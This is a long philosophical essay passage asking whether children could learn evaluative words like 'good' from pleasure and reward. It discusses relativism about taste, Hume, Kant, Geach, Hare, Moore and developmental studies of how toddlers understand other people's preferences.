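A change of taste shows the same gap within one person. In *Faultless Disagreement*, the philosopher Max Kölbel (2004) describes believing on Monday that Matisse is better than Picasso and that he prefers Matisse. By Wednesday he has looked at more paintings and changed his mind. He says he would now call Monday's belief about the painters false and the one about his preference true. If 'better' meant 'preferred by me', he would have to treat the two beliefs alike. So if Nora comes to like tomato soup, she can say 'I was wrong about it' without denying that she used to dislike it.

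Someone who still thinks 'good' means 'pleasant to me' can reply that people only think they disagree. MacFarlane answers that the theory then loses its advantage, because it implies the same widespread error among ordinary speakers that made an objective property of tastiness hard to believe in. A more careful reply is that Tom and Nora disagree about what should count as 'good', not about the soup. Lasersohn objects that a bystander can say 'Tom thinks the soup is good, but Nora thinks it isn't', which seems to report a conflict between their beliefs about the soup. His objection assumes that such reports describe the content of people's beliefs. This is the usual view in semantics, though he notes that some linguists dispute it.

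Even on this theory, a learner needs more than a link between a word and her own pleasure. With only that link, Nora might take Tom's 'good' as a sign that *she* will enjoy the soup. She also has to learn that 'good' refers to the pleasure of whoever is speaking, just as 'I' refers to whoever is speaking.

### A clash of attitudes

Stevenson's own answer is that the conflict is real, but is between attitudes rather than beliefs. People disagree in belief when their beliefs can't both be true, and in attitude when their attitudes can't both be satisfied. In his example of disagreement in attitude, two men are planning dinner, and one wants to eat at a restaurant the other dislikes. They could agree on every fact about the menu and still not agree on where to go.

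On this account, Tom's 'It's good' expresses his liking for the soup and encourages Nora to like it too. Her 'No' expresses dislike and resists his encouragement. Stevenson first paraphrases 'This is good' as 'We like this', said the way a mother tells her children that they all like to be neat, hoping that saying so will make it true. He then admits that no paraphrase is exact. 'I like this; do so as well' comes fairly close, but nobody can like a thing by trying to, and an order draws attention to the effort, whereas 'good' works by suggestion and keeps attention on the soup.

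The word can do this because of its emotive meaning, which Stevenson defines as a tendency, built up through the history of a word's use, to produce or result from feelings in people. He says that words like 'good' acquired theirs through repeated use in emotional situations. This amounts to conditioning, which fits the reward account well. The meals at which Nora learned to say 'good' when pleased could also have given the word its influence on her when other people say it.

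Reasons still matter in such a dispute, because attitudes often depend on beliefs. If Tom mentions that the soup is mostly red pepper, Nora may try another spoonful. But two people might share every belief, reason without error, and still differ in attitude because of temperament or early training. Stevenson concluded that science isn't guaranteed to settle arguments about value.

But people do say 'That's false' in these arguments, and a clash of attitudes alone doesn't seem to justify saying it. In one of MacFarlane's examples, Lizzie says 'I like Sam!' and Sal, who hates him, replies 'You're wrong, I hate him.' Their attitudes clash, but the reply is strange. People also take back what they have said about food, whereas an expression of attitude such as a leer can be regretted but not taken back.

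Stevenson's definition has another problem. Under it, two people disagree in attitude only if neither is content to leave the other's attitude alone. Suppose Nora is delighted that Tom likes the soup, because he will finish her bowl. She doesn't want to change his attitude, so they don't disagree in attitude under this definition, yet her 'No, it isn't' contradicts him as directly as before.

Stevenson has some room to reply. In the 1937 essay, he made discontent a condition only of 'full-bodied' disagreement, and elsewhere he denied that 'good' is purely emotive, like 'hurrah'. Ethical judgments also express beliefs, and a belief can be false. But it isn't clear which belief Nora rejects. If Tom's remark expresses the belief that he likes the soup, she doesn't dispute it, and the muddle about pronouns returns. Later expressivists, who hold that such remarks express attitudes, have tried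 to rebuild the logic of 'not' and 'if' for attitudes. Kölbel argues that if they succeed, they face the same puzzle as everyone else about how two people can contradict each other without either being at fault.

Reward could teach much of what a learner needs here. If Nora says a dish is good and her brother reaches for it, she learns that the word influences what people do. She must also learn to resist that influence when others call something good, and to tell which facts about a dish are likely to change someone's mind.

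### Truth relative to a judge

Many people who hear the exchange about the soup want to say that Tom and Nora contradict each other but that neither is wrong. Kölbel defines such a faultless disagreement as one where one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He doesn't claim that every dispute about taste is faultless, since Nora might have confused today's soup with yesterday's. He also presents a short argument that no dispute could be faultless. Applied to the soup, it runs as follows.

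1. Tom believes that the soup is good, and Nora believes that it isn't.
2. If the soup is good, Nora believes something untrue.
3. If the soup isn't good, Tom believes something untrue.
4. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
5. So either Tom or Nora has made a mistake.

Anyone who holds that 'good' means 'pleasant to me' rejects line 1, because on that view Nora doesn't believe the negation of what Tom believes. A realist accepts line 5 and says that either Tom or Nora is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. Kölbel finds this puzzling when both have tasted the soup properly and reasoned well, because it is hard to see how a flawless method could have led one of them to a false belief. The philosopher Crispin Wright has suggested using intuitionistic logic, in which one can't assume that the soup either is good or isn't. That blocks the step to line 5, but a variant of the argument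 still proves that Tom and Nora are not both free of mistakes, so faultless disagreement remains impossible.

Kölbel proposes replacing line 4 with the claim that it is a mistake to believe a proposition that isn't true from one's own perspective. A perspective is a function that assigns a truth value to each proposition. Tom's perspective assigns 'true' to the proposition that the soup is good, and Nora's assigns 'false'. Everyone's perspective must assign the same value to a proposition about how many chairs are in the room, so if two people disagree about that, one of them is still wrong.

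In a common treatment, the content of a sentence is the set of pairs of a time and a possible world at which the sentence is true. Lasersohn adds a person to each pair. The content of 'The soup is good' is then, roughly, the set of triples (time, world, person) such that the soup pleases that person at that time in that world. The triple for this lunch and Tom belongs to that set, while the triple for this lunch and Nora belongs to the content of her denial. No triple belongs to both contents, so they are contradictory by the ordinary definition. Yet Tom's sentence is true relative to Tom, and Nora's is true relative to Nora. Unlike when 'good' is read as 'pleasant to me', Nora is now denying the same thing that Tom affirms.

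Whether Tom and Nora really disagree depends on whose taste is used to judge their remarks. Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, observes that judging each remark by its author's taste looks at first like the everyday idea of 'your truth' and 'my truth'. Tom could then say 'Nora spoke truly, and so did I', and it is hard to see what they would be arguing about. MacFarlane doesn't count such a view as relativism. In his version, the taste that matters is the assessor's, so Tom finds Nora's claim inaccurate by his taste, and she finds his inaccurate by hers. In *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, his comments on a book by those two philosophers, MacFarlane argues that both can accept that if one assertion is accurate, the other is not. Lasersohn's theory can give this result as well. As MacFarlane explains it, people may judge by their own taste, the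 'autocentric' stance, or by somebody else's, the 'exocentric' one. Nora might take the exocentric stance when choosing a soup for Tom.

The same idea explains why Nora would take back her old verdict if she came to like tomatoes. On MacFarlane's account, what she may assert depends on her taste when she speaks, but whether she should withdraw it depends on her taste when she reconsiders. Her remark is therefore "faultless" in the sense that Tom can't accuse her of misusing the word, though he must still call the remark inaccurate.

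*Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* raises a different objection. Disagreement is sometimes a reason to think again, but the paper argues that a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either party to revise a belief. A relativist can reply that disputes about taste don't require this either. If other people see red where Nora sees green, she will suspect the lighting or her eyes, but Tom's enjoyment of the soup doesn't make her suspect that anything is wrong. This reply doesn't explain why they argue. Kölbel accepts that people argue because they presume that one side must be wrong, and that arguing helps them to pool what they know. He thinks a sensible language has this presumption for some subjects and drops it for others, but that doesn't explain why people argue about subjects where they have dropped it. *Disputing Taste* adds that aesthetic disputes often grow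 into long exchanges of reasons and help people to form and regulate their aesthetic practices, which a theory doesn't explain merely by allowing for faultless disagreement. Arguments about soup may have a practical explanation, since a family that cooks one pot for everybody has a reason to try to bring its tastes together.

If relativism is right, a child must learn when to call a food good, when to reject another person's verdict and when to withdraw her own. Linking the word to present pleasure would teach her only the first of these. She must also learn which subjects allow this kind of disagreement. Kölbel thinks teachers convey this through what they correct. They usually let a learner call chocolate ice cream delicious even if they don't find it delicious themselves, but they would correct a learner who called it delicious and never wanted to eat it.

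### Practised critics

According to the philosopher David Hume, Nora could be mistaken about the soup even though she has reported her own displeasure accurately. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume grants much of what a relativist would want. He first sets out a view on which a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand different feelings about one object may all be right. But he notices that people don't treat all tastes as equal. They think it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, with Milton.

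Hume therefore looks for a standard in the feelings of people whose faculties are in good order. A man with a fever, for example, wouldn't claim that he can judge flavours. A good critic must also perceive fine detail, which Hume calls delicacy, and have practice, experience in comparing works, freedom from prejudice and good sense. The joint verdict of such critics is the standard of taste. So if Nora has a cold or a childhood prejudice against tomatoes, and experienced, open-minded tasters agree that the soup is good, she is wrong to say that it isn't.

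This looks circular, because if good soup is what good critics like, and good critics are the people who like good soup, nobody can identify either. Hume replies with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. Both think it good, except that one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the cask is empty, people find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. The key is evidence that both men had delicate palates, and nobody has to decide whether the wine was good before accepting it.

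To show that a taste of leather makes wine worse, Hume relies on a further claim about human nature, that certain qualities naturally please people whose senses are sound. His evidence is lasting admiration: Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. This kind of evidence is stronger for epics than for tomato soup. Hume also allowed for innocent differences of age and temperament among good judges. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Disagreement about tomato soup may well be another innocent difference.

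MacFarlane's example of an apple tasting counts against Hume's standard as an account of 'tasty'. Sam, who has only ever eaten supermarket apples, enrols in a four-week tasting course. The instructor assures him that his tastes will have changed completely by the end. On the first day, the instructor hands him four apples and asks which is the tastiest. If 'tasty' meant 'pleasing to a trained palate', Sam ought to say that he can't tell yet, but he will almost certainly just pick one.

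Davies, in *Using “not tasty” at the Dinner Table*, describes a setting in which speakers don't follow their own pleasure in this way, and argues that 'not tasty' could therefore still have an objective meaning. Lasersohn suggests that people defer to wine experts about quality but probably wouldn't call a wine they disliked 'tasty' on an expert's word. 'Good' seems to cover both quality and personal taste. After telling the instructor which apple he likes best, Sam could still sensibly ask which are the good ones.

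Relativism doesn't explain why Sam is taking the course. A relativist can say that in four weeks Sam will take back today's verdict. But if he then lost his new taste after ten more years of eating supermarket apples, he would take back the trained verdict too. Relativism explains both retractions in the same way, so it can't explain why he would call only the first change an improvement. Hume can explain the difference. He says a beginner has a vague impression of the whole, and practice lets him perceive each part and judge it separately. By the end of the course, Sam can tell apart flavours that he used to confuse.

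To use 'good' by Hume's standard, a learner needs reasons to doubt her own pleasure. She must know when a cold or a grudge is affecting her, and she must find out whose palate is better than hers. She can't learn that from a parent's approval. The parent who trained Nora to call olives good, for example, may have been a poor judge of them.

### The agreeable and the beautiful

Hume thought taste in food closely resembled taste in poetry. Immanuel Kant distinguished them in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). If a man says that Canary wine is agreeable, Kant observes, he readily accepts the correction that it is agreeable *to him*. Kant thinks it would be ridiculous for him to say that a building or a poem is beautiful for him. When he calls it beautiful, he speaks as if beauty were a property of the thing, and he demands that others agree, though he isn't predicting that they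 will and may know that they don't.

Suppose Tom calls his soup tasty and Nora disagrees. He can fall back on "Well, I like it" and give up very little of what he said, but if he calls the painted bowl beautiful and then falls back on the same reply, he has abandoned his claim. Kant could be right about this difference even if people who say "tasty" don't just mean "tasty to me", as MacFarlane's evidence suggests. Kant is describing what a speaker will settle for after a challenge, and MacFarlane is describing what the speaker claimed before it.

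Kant thought the demand for agreement was legitimate because pleasure in beauty doesn't depend on wanting the object, whereas the pleasure of soup depends on hunger. He argued that pleasure in beauty comes from a free interplay of imagination and understanding, which all human beings have. Philosophers still dispute whether that justifies the demand. Kant did not think critics could prove their verdicts. A guest who hears that every ingredient of a dish is pleasant and wholesome will still judge it by his own taste, and so will someone who hears a critic praise a poem.

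In Quine's theory of learning, a child learns from the kind of pleasure that makes them want to repeat an episode. This pleasure belongs with what Kant called the agreeable. However strong it is, it doesn't imply that other people should share it. Nora may enjoy a pear far more than any painting without ever thinking that Tom ought to enjoy it too.

### What pleasure leaves out of taste

The reward account explains why Tom and Nora differ over tomatoes and agree about strawberries. It explains Nora's "No, it isn't" less well. Reward could teach her to say those words at the right moment, since her mother takes the bowl away when she says them, but it wouldn't lead her to withdraw last year's verdict or to think that her remark and Tom's can't both be true.

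She may get that idea from other words. By the time she argues about soup, she has answered many questions like 'Red?' and learned that when other people say 'no' to her 'yes', she has probably made a mistake. 'Good' takes the same 'yes' and 'no' as 'red' and fits into the same places in a sentence. If she applies that lesson to 'good', her sense that she and Tom are contradicting each other comes from how the word is used like other words, not from pleasure. This is a guess, and testing it would take studies of how children judge such disputes.

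Improvement in taste is harder to explain. If Nora comes to like tomatoes, the theory can explain the change by repeated exposure, and if she later stops liking them, by a run of bad ones. But to say that her taste got better in the first case and worse in the second, she needs some basis besides the pleasure itself, such as noticing the basil she used to overlook.

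## What must a speaker know about 'good' that pleasure does not teach?

Suppose Nora has learned to say 'good' when something pleases her. Her rule will sometimes predict when adults use the word, as with soup, because people mostly want soup to taste nice. But adults also call knives, vaccines and excuses good, and they want other things from these. To follow those uses, Nora has to know what people want from each kind of thing, and pleasure alone would not teach her that.

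### Good knives and good stomachs

The British philosopher Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), starts from a difference between 'good' and 'red'. He imagines seeing that a distant object is red while a colour-blind friend with keener eyes sees that it is a car. Together they know that it is a red car. They couldn't learn that it is a good car by one of them finding out that it is good and the other that it is a car.

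He calls adjectives like 'red' predicative and adjectives like 'good' attributive. 'Big' is also attributive, because a big flea is big only for a flea and is not a big animal. On his view, a thing can be good or bad only as a thing of some kind, so when the speaker leaves out the noun, the hearer has to supply it. 'Seggie is good' might mean that Seggie is a good man or a good deer-stalker, and a listener who doesn't know whether Seggie is a man, a dog or a Highland stream can't follow the conversation.

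Geach argues that 'good' has one meaning, though no single quality makes all good things good. A good knife is sharp, a good stomach digests food, and a good poison kills. He compares 'good' to 'square of' in arithmetic. We double 2 to get its square and treble 3 to get its square, but 'square of' means the same thing in both cases, and anyone who knows the number can work out the square. In the same way, he thinks, anyone who really knows what a knife is can work out what a good one is like, whatever her tastes.

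Nora's rule ignores what kind of thing she is judging. Suppose she loves a blunt old knife with a mother-of-pearl handle. It pleases her just as much when she thinks of it as an ornament or a paperweight, so by her rule it is a good knife. Everyone else would call it a bad knife and perhaps a good ornament. A defender of the pleasure account could rightly reply that it doesn't please her *as a knife*, but she can be displeased with it as a knife only if she knows that knives are for cutting.

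Geach's account also suggests why the pleasure rule works so well for puddings and jokes. People want these things mainly for pleasure, so a speaker who understands the noun will judge them by pleasure. But the noun doesn't settle whose pleasure counts, so Tom and Nora can still disagree about the soup.

Geach probably goes too far when he denies that any event can be good or bad. He says 'event' is too empty a word to set a standard. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism but a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him. Yet 'It's good that nobody was hurt' makes sense, and it is hard to find a noun that would complete it. The pleasure rule may fit such sentences, since people who say them are often pleased, but this doesn't help the rule explain what makes a knife good.

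### The missionary and the cannibals

'Knife' sets a fairly clear standard, but 'man' doesn't, and Geach admits that the step from 'man' to 'good man' is much more difficult. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare argued instead that good knives and good men are both called 'good' because people use the word to commend them. On his view the word has two kinds of meaning. Its descriptive meaning gives information about the thing and depends on the criteria speakers apply to that class of thing, such as sharpness in knives. Its prescriptive meaning, the commending, stays the same for every class. Someone who knows about knives and takes up the violin must learn new criteria, but she already knows that calling a violin good commends it.

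In Hare's best-known illustration, a missionary arrives on an island of cannibals. He learns from his phrase book that their most general word of praise happens to be 'good'. He applies it to gentle, humble people. This surprises the islanders, who apply it to fierce men with large collections of scalps. But they understand that he is praising the people he calls good, and both sides can tell that they disagree about what sort of person to admire.

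Suppose 'good' only described people, and each side's criteria gave its meaning. The missionary's word would mean something like 'gentle', and the islanders' word would mean 'rich in scalps'. The islanders could accept everything he said, since they can see that his friends are gentle and own no scalps. Merli (2020), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, sums up the principle behind Hare's argument: people really disagree only if they mean the same thing by the disputed words, and otherwise they are talking past one another.

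Reward could have taught the missionary and the islanders which people to call good. The missionary's parents smiled when he called a kind neighbour good, and the islanders' parents smiled when their children said it of a warrior. These lessons have no examples in common, so if the two sides still mean the same thing by "good", each child must also have noticed that adults hold up the people they call good for others to admire and copy. A child might learn this by watching whom her parents approve of, but she wouldn't learn it from her own pleasure.

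Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons later built a similar case, Moral Twin Earth, against causal theories of reference, which say that a word refers to whatever causes people to use it in the right sort of way. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* explains their objection that such a theory is plausible for proper names and for natural kinds such as water, but not for moral words. In an example from *Moral Kombat*, Sonya says that policies promoting gender inequality are wrong, and Kano, who comes from another world, says that they aren't. If different causes govern 'wrong' in their two worlds, Kano isn't denying what Sonya affirms, though he certainly seems to be. If the pleasure account is meant to explain what 'good' means, and not only how children learn it, then it is a theory of this kind, and people with different pleasures would be talking about different things when they call something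 good.

*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* replies with Geach's point about nouns, treating 'good' as always attributive and moral goodness as a relational property of human beings. If that is right, the missionary and the islanders are both talking about good human beings, and they can disagree about what one is like, as two buyers can disagree about what makes a good car. The reply needs 'human being' to set a standard, a step Geach found difficult. These cases are also all invented, and English speakers have no special authority on how to translate a word from an imaginary language. Still, on either Hare's or Geach's account, the two sides share something other than a list of the things that pleased them.

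### Good medicine and good burglars

When Nora has a cough, her father gives her a bitter syrup and tells her it is good medicine. By her rule, she should deny this. An adult can say 'It's good medicine, and I hate it' without contradiction.

The syrup soothes her cough an hour later, so the defender may say that pleasure can still teach her it is good, provided she connects the relief with the spoonful. This doesn't help with a vaccine, which makes her arm sore and then, if it works, has no effect she can notice. To call the vaccine good, she has to know about an illness she never caught, and as with the copper in the chemist's test tube, she can't get that fact from the scene in front of her.

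People also call things good without commending them. Geach mentions a good burglar and a good cut-throat. A commando leader might use such a description to pick men for a special job, but most people who say "He's a good burglar" aren't recommending him to anyone. Someone he has robbed can say it without any pleasure. This counts against Hare's view that commending is the constant part of the word's meaning.

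Philosophers who shared Hare's view had an answer, which Geach illustrates with a newspaper report that the English cricketer Len Hutton was batting on a good wicket, meaning the strip of ground between the bowler and the batsman. The reporter isn't urging readers to find a wicket like it. According to these philosophers, he is using 'good' as if in quotation marks, for the sort of wicket that cricket fans would call good. Geach replies that somebody who understood cricket but cared nothing for it could work out what makes a wicket good for batting without asking the fans. He adds that a doctor can say a patient has a good stomach, even though there is no group of stomach enthusiasts whose opinion the doctor could be reporting.

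Geach seems right about wickets and stomachs, but the quotation marks fit some other cases. Nora dislikes olives, but if her mother sends her to the market for some, she can still point to a tub and say 'Those are the good ones', because she knows which olives her mother was pleased with last time. She has learned a use of 'good' from her mother's approval that she couldn't have learned from her own pleasure or from knowing what an olive is.

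Geach agrees with Hare that 'good' is connected with choice. He says that someone who wants a knife will normally choose one he thinks good, and he doubts that anyone could make sense of a people who regularly did the opposite. *Meaning and Deeds*, which defends Hare's side, notes that nobody in the dispute denies that people who say 'That is good' are commending something. The two sides disagree about whether commending is part of the word's meaning. On either view, a child who had never noticed that people use 'good' when choosing things, or helping others to choose, would not have understood the word.

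### Pleasant, but is it good?

The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that nobody can define 'good'. Someone who agrees that an afternoon of gossip was pleasant can still ask whether it was good, and she understands the question even though she may not know the answer. If 'good' meant 'pleasant', she would be asking whether a pleasant afternoon was pleasant, which nobody could doubt. Moore thought that the same problem arises for every definition. He tried a subtler one, that good things are those we desire to desire, and found that one could still ask whether it is good to desire to desire them. He concluded that 'good' stands for something simple that cannot be analysed.

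If everyone in Nora's class cheers for whoever finishes lunch first, she can know that they approve and still ask whether finishing first is a good thing to do. This is an example of what philosophers call the open question argument. Moore applied the argument to "approved" as well as to "pleasant" and "desired", so it bears on both halves of the reward account.

Moore's argument has serious faults as a proof about definition. In *Toward Reunion in Philosophy*, the American philosopher Morton White (1963) distinguishes two questions Moore might be asking about the property of being pleasant. The first is whether that property is itself a good thing. But if this question makes sense, so does the question whether being a female fox is a good thing, and nobody concludes that 'vixen' has no definition. The second is whether being pleasant is the same property as being good. Moore's test then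 works only if nobody can sensibly ask whether being a vixen is the same as being a female fox. But if nobody can sensibly ask this, nobody can sensibly assert it either, so even Moore's successful analyses, such as 'to be a brother is to be a male sibling', would be senseless.

The standard objection is that two words with different meanings may name a single property, and an open question can't rule that out. People who knew water well could once ask whether it was H₂O, and the question was open, yet water is H₂O. Goodness could turn out to be pleasantness in the same way, even though 'It's pleasant, but is it good?' sounds like a real question. Moore knew that two properties can belong to exactly the same things. White reports that Moore accepted that all yellow objects might reflect light of a certain wavelength, but denied that this was what yellowness is. The objection goes further,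 because it allows that goodness and pleasantness may be one property.

Followers of Quine also object to Moore's argument, because Quine rejected any sharp line between sentences that are true because of what their words mean and sentences that are true because of the facts. In *Ethics, Persuasion and Truth* (1984), J. J. C. Smart therefore tries to write about ethics using the notion of meaning as little as possible. Without that notion, Moore can't infer a difference in meaning from an open question.

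These objections leave open the possibility that goodness is pleasantness, but they don't show that a child could learn 'good' from pleasure. The chemists who found out what water is made of could already use the word 'water', and anyone who discovered that goodness was pleasantness would already have to be able to use 'good'. Competent speakers also treat 'It's pleasant, but is it good?' differently from 'It's red, but is it red?'. Quine could accept this as a fact about how people talk without saying anything about meanings. If Nora has learned only to say 'good' when she is pleased, the two questions should sound equally silly to her.

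*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a reply to work by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, argues that the open question is not only about language. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth might know what is right by the standards of each planet and still have to ask which standards to follow. Similarly, when Nora enjoys a food that her mother disapproves of, she can know both facts and still not know what to do.

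### 'If lying is bad'

The uses so far have mostly been whole remarks about some particular thing. People also put 'good' and 'bad' into longer sentences, where they may not be rating anything. Consider this argument:

1. If lying is bad, then getting your little brother to lie is bad.
2. Lying is bad.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is bad.

In *Assertion*, Geach (1965) used a similar argument, about tormenting a cat, against philosophers who held that calling an act bad condemns it rather than describes it. Someone who says line 2 on its own condemns lying, but a father who says line 1 doesn't. He may be undecided about lying, or he may think it harmless. If 'bad' gets its meaning from the act of condemning, it has one meaning in line 2 and another in the first half of line 1.

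The argument would fail if 'bad' changed meaning partway through. 'If that's a bat, it can fly. That's a bat. So it can fly' proves nothing if the first 'bat' means the animal and the second means a cricket bat. But anyone who accepts lines 1 and 2 of the argument about 'bad' has to accept line 3. So 'bad' must mean the same thing in all four places, and its meaning can't be an act that the speaker performs in only some of them. The general principle, which Geach took from the German logician Gottlob Frege, is that a thought can have the same content whether or not anyone asserts it.

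This is called the embedding problem. It is an objection to noncognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes and don't make claims that could be true or false. It also applies to Stevenson's account of 'good' as expressing a liking.

Hare replied that commands have a logic of their own. If someone says 'Take all the boxes to the station', and this is one of the boxes, it follows that you are to take this one. Geach credits him for trying, but says Hare has no model of this kind that fits the argument about the cat. The problem is clear in line 1, because 'If don't lie, then...' isn't a sentence.

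Simon Blackburn, a British philosopher, suggested in the 1980s that line 1 expresses an attitude to a combination of attitudes. The father disapproves of anyone who condemns lying but doesn't condemn getting a little brother to lie. If he condemns lying himself and refuses to accept line 3, he has the combination he disapproves of. Critics answered that Blackburn's account shows the father to be hypocritical or weak-willed, but doesn't explain why he has contradicted himself.

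The American philosopher Allan Gibbard offered a more formal answer, which resembles Lasersohn's treatment of 'fun'. He evaluates a sentence at a pair consisting of a possible world and a complete set of norms. Line 1 excludes every pair whose norms forbid lying but allow getting a brother to lie. Line 2 excludes every pair whose norms allow lying. The norms in every remaining pair forbid both, so line 3 is true at each of those pairs. 'Bad' has the same meaning throughout, and the argument is valid. Philosophers still dispute whether excluding a set of norms is a matter of attitude or just a belief about which norms are correct.

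*The Case of the Disappearing Semicolon* describes the philosopher Daniel Boisvert's view that a speaker who says tormenting the cat is bad asserts that it has a certain property, F, and also expresses a dislike of everything that is F. The argument is valid because of F. The speaker can express the same dislike in line 1, since it is a dislike of F things in general and doesn't depend on whether the act is F. But Boisvert needs a property that is the same for every speaker, and 'pleases me' varies from speaker to speaker. His reply works for somebody who has already learned to use 'good' or 'bad' for more than her own reactions.

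When Nora says 'If the soup is good, I'll have two bowls', she hasn't tasted the soup, so she has no pleasure to go by. She has this part of the problem with every word, since she can also say 'If the light is red, we stop' with nothing red in sight. The harder question is what she is supposing about the soup. If she is supposing that it will please her, the word keeps its meaning and her reasoning is sound, but 'good' then means 'pleasant to me', and both Tom's contradictions and Moore's question count against that. If 'good' only expresses her liking, she has no liking to express yet, and Geach's objection applies.

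### How far can analogy stretch the word?

A defender of Quine can grant all of this and reply that reward was only meant to explain how a child begins to learn 'good'. Quine allowed that children learn much of their language from the sentences in which words occur, so they could learn the rest of the use of 'good' that way too.

Suppose Nora can already say 'good pear' and 'good soup'. Her father tries to slice a loaf, gets annoyed with the knife, switches to another and says 'That's a good knife'. She has seen him look satisfied before and has heard 'good' before a noun, so she could work out roughly what he means. A good knife is to somebody cutting bread what a good pear is to somebody eating. After a few more cases, such as a good pen and a good hiding place, she could go on to 'good medicine', which people take to get well, and even 'good burglar'. She could learn 'if' from sentences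 about red lights and rain, and then use it with 'good'. In the same way, she could learn to say 'No, it isn't' and to draw Geach's inference.

This account is reasonable, and nothing in Geach or Hare rules it out, since neither was explaining how children learn. A purely logical treatment doesn't explain why we use one word for both pears and knives, but this account does, because in each case somebody gets what he wanted.

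By the time Nora learns to call a knife good, her own pleasure no longer guides her. She has to see what her father wants, what the knife is for and whether it does the job. The pear and the knife are alike in that each serves somebody's purpose, and she can see this while feeling nothing or, in the burglar's case, while feeling annoyed. Similarity and reward coincide only in the first lessons. After that, she learns "good" much as she learns other words, by picking out a likeness that has nothing to do with her reward for speaking.

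So the defender has to give up 'alone'. This concession matters more for 'good' than for 'red'. Reward alone doesn't give a child full command of either word, but 'red' needs less correction. When Nora learns to say 'If the light is red, we stop', she means the colour she learned from balls and scarves. Even 'red hair', which is closer to orange, departs only a little from what she learned. 'Good medicine' contradicts what she learned, because by her first rule the syrup was bad. Between the pear and the syrup, she has to stop treating her own pleasure as what makes 'good' the right word, and treat it as one of the many things that people want.

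## Do children in fact learn evaluative words from reward?

Studies of children can test Quine's theory of learning. Applied to 'good', the theory predicts that children will use evaluative words first for things they enjoy, and that they will go by their own pleasure, not anybody else's. Skinner's version also predicts that a child will keep using such a word only if adults react well when she says it, which Quine's 1973 version doesn't require.

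### First words for food

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar observation to students in Cambridge in 1938. In their notes, now known as his *Lectures on Aesthetics*, he says that a child learns words like 'beautiful' and 'fine' roughly as interjections, and generally applies 'good' first to food. Adults teach these words with exaggerated faces and gestures, and the child learns to say the word instead of making the face. He adds that someone trying to find an unknown tribe's word for 'good' would look for smiles, gestures, food and toys.

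Wittgenstein's remark describes a different process from the reward account, though the two sound alike. He thinks the word replaces a smile, and nobody has to reward the child for the replacement. She must already understand the gestures, and according to one student's notes, he added that otherwise she could understand nothing. So if children do first say 'good' about food, this supports Wittgenstein as much as Quine. Wittgenstein gave no evidence for the remark, which he seems to have thought obvious.

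The MacArthur-Bates inventories, checklists on which parents tick the words their toddler says, fit his remark quite well. They list 'yum yum' and 'ouch' with the animal noises and sound effects, and 'good', 'bad', 'nice' and 'yucky' with the describing words. But a parent who ticks 'good' doesn't record whether the toddler said it about a biscuit, a drawing or the dog.

For *Early Reasoning About Desires* (1997), the psychologists Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik asked parents to go through a list of 37 words for inner states, including words for positive emotions and moral judgments, and describe a situation for each one their child had used. The 14-month-olds used an average of 1.4 of these words, and the 18-month-olds used 3.9. Inge Bretherton and Marjorie Beeghly, who had devised the original questionnaire in 1982, interviewed mothers of 28-month-olds and found that the children applied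 most of their inner-state words to other people as well as to themselves.

'Want' is easier to study than 'good'. Henry Wellman and Karen Bartsch, whose work Repacholi and Gopnik summarise, found that children used 'want' for inner states from about 18 months. By their second birthday the children talked about different people wanting different things, and from about 30 months they could say that one person wants something another doesn't. Harner and Khemlani (2022) collected more than 450 uses of 'want' from recorded conversations between children and their caretakers, and tracked what the children said was wanted and by whom. They could do this because 'want' usually comes with a subject, the person who wants something. The subject of 'Juice good' is the juice, so the phrase doesn't identify who likes it. A two-year-old who says it while drinking may mean that she likes the juice, that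 people like it, or that it is the kind of thing her mother praises, and researchers can't tell which from a recording.

Praise such as 'good girl' makes the recordings even harder to interpret. A toddler who says 'good' about an empty plate may be repeating the praise she got for finishing her food.

### Crackers and broccoli

Repacholi and Gopnik's main experiment used food to test what children understand about liking, not which words they use. They tested 81 children aged about 14 months and 78 aged about 18 months. Each child had 45 seconds to try goldfish-shaped crackers and raw broccoli. As the researchers had hoped, 93 per cent preferred the crackers.

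An experimenter then tasted both foods in front of the child. She looked delighted with one and said 'Mmm!', and looked disgusted with the other and said 'Eww!', for about ten seconds each. For half of the children she liked the crackers, which matched the usual preference, and for the rest she liked the broccoli, which didn't. She then held out her hand, palm up, midway between the bowls and asked 'Can you give me some?', so the child had to work out which food she wanted from her earlier reactions.

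Many children gave her nothing. The results for those who gave her something are as follows, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Age | What the experimenter liked | Children who gave her food | Gave her the food she liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | Crackers | 18 | 13 (72%) |
| 14 months | Broccoli | 8 | 1 (13%) |
| 18 months | Crackers | 29 | 22 (76%) |
| 18 months | Broccoli | 26 | 18 (69%) |

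The 14-month-olds gave the experimenter crackers regardless of which food she had liked. The 18-month-olds mostly gave her the food she had liked, even when it was broccoli and they preferred crackers. The change seems to come quickly. Repacholi and Gopnik split the 18-month-olds at about 18 months and a week, and in the broccoli condition half of the younger children gave her the wrong food, compared with one in twelve of the older children.

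The result for the 14-month-olds is weaker than its fame suggests because it depends on eight infants. Four in five of those who saw the experimenter enjoy broccoli gave her nothing, compared with about half of those who saw her enjoy crackers. Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that some of them were disturbed by a person who liked broccoli. If so, the infants who had begun to notice that tastes differ may have been the ones who gave nothing and were therefore not counted.

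The argument about 'good' assumed that a child can group good things only by whether they please her. By 18 months, she can also group things by whether they please somebody else. So when her father takes an olive and says 'good' with obvious delight, she could connect the word with what pleases her or with what pleases him.

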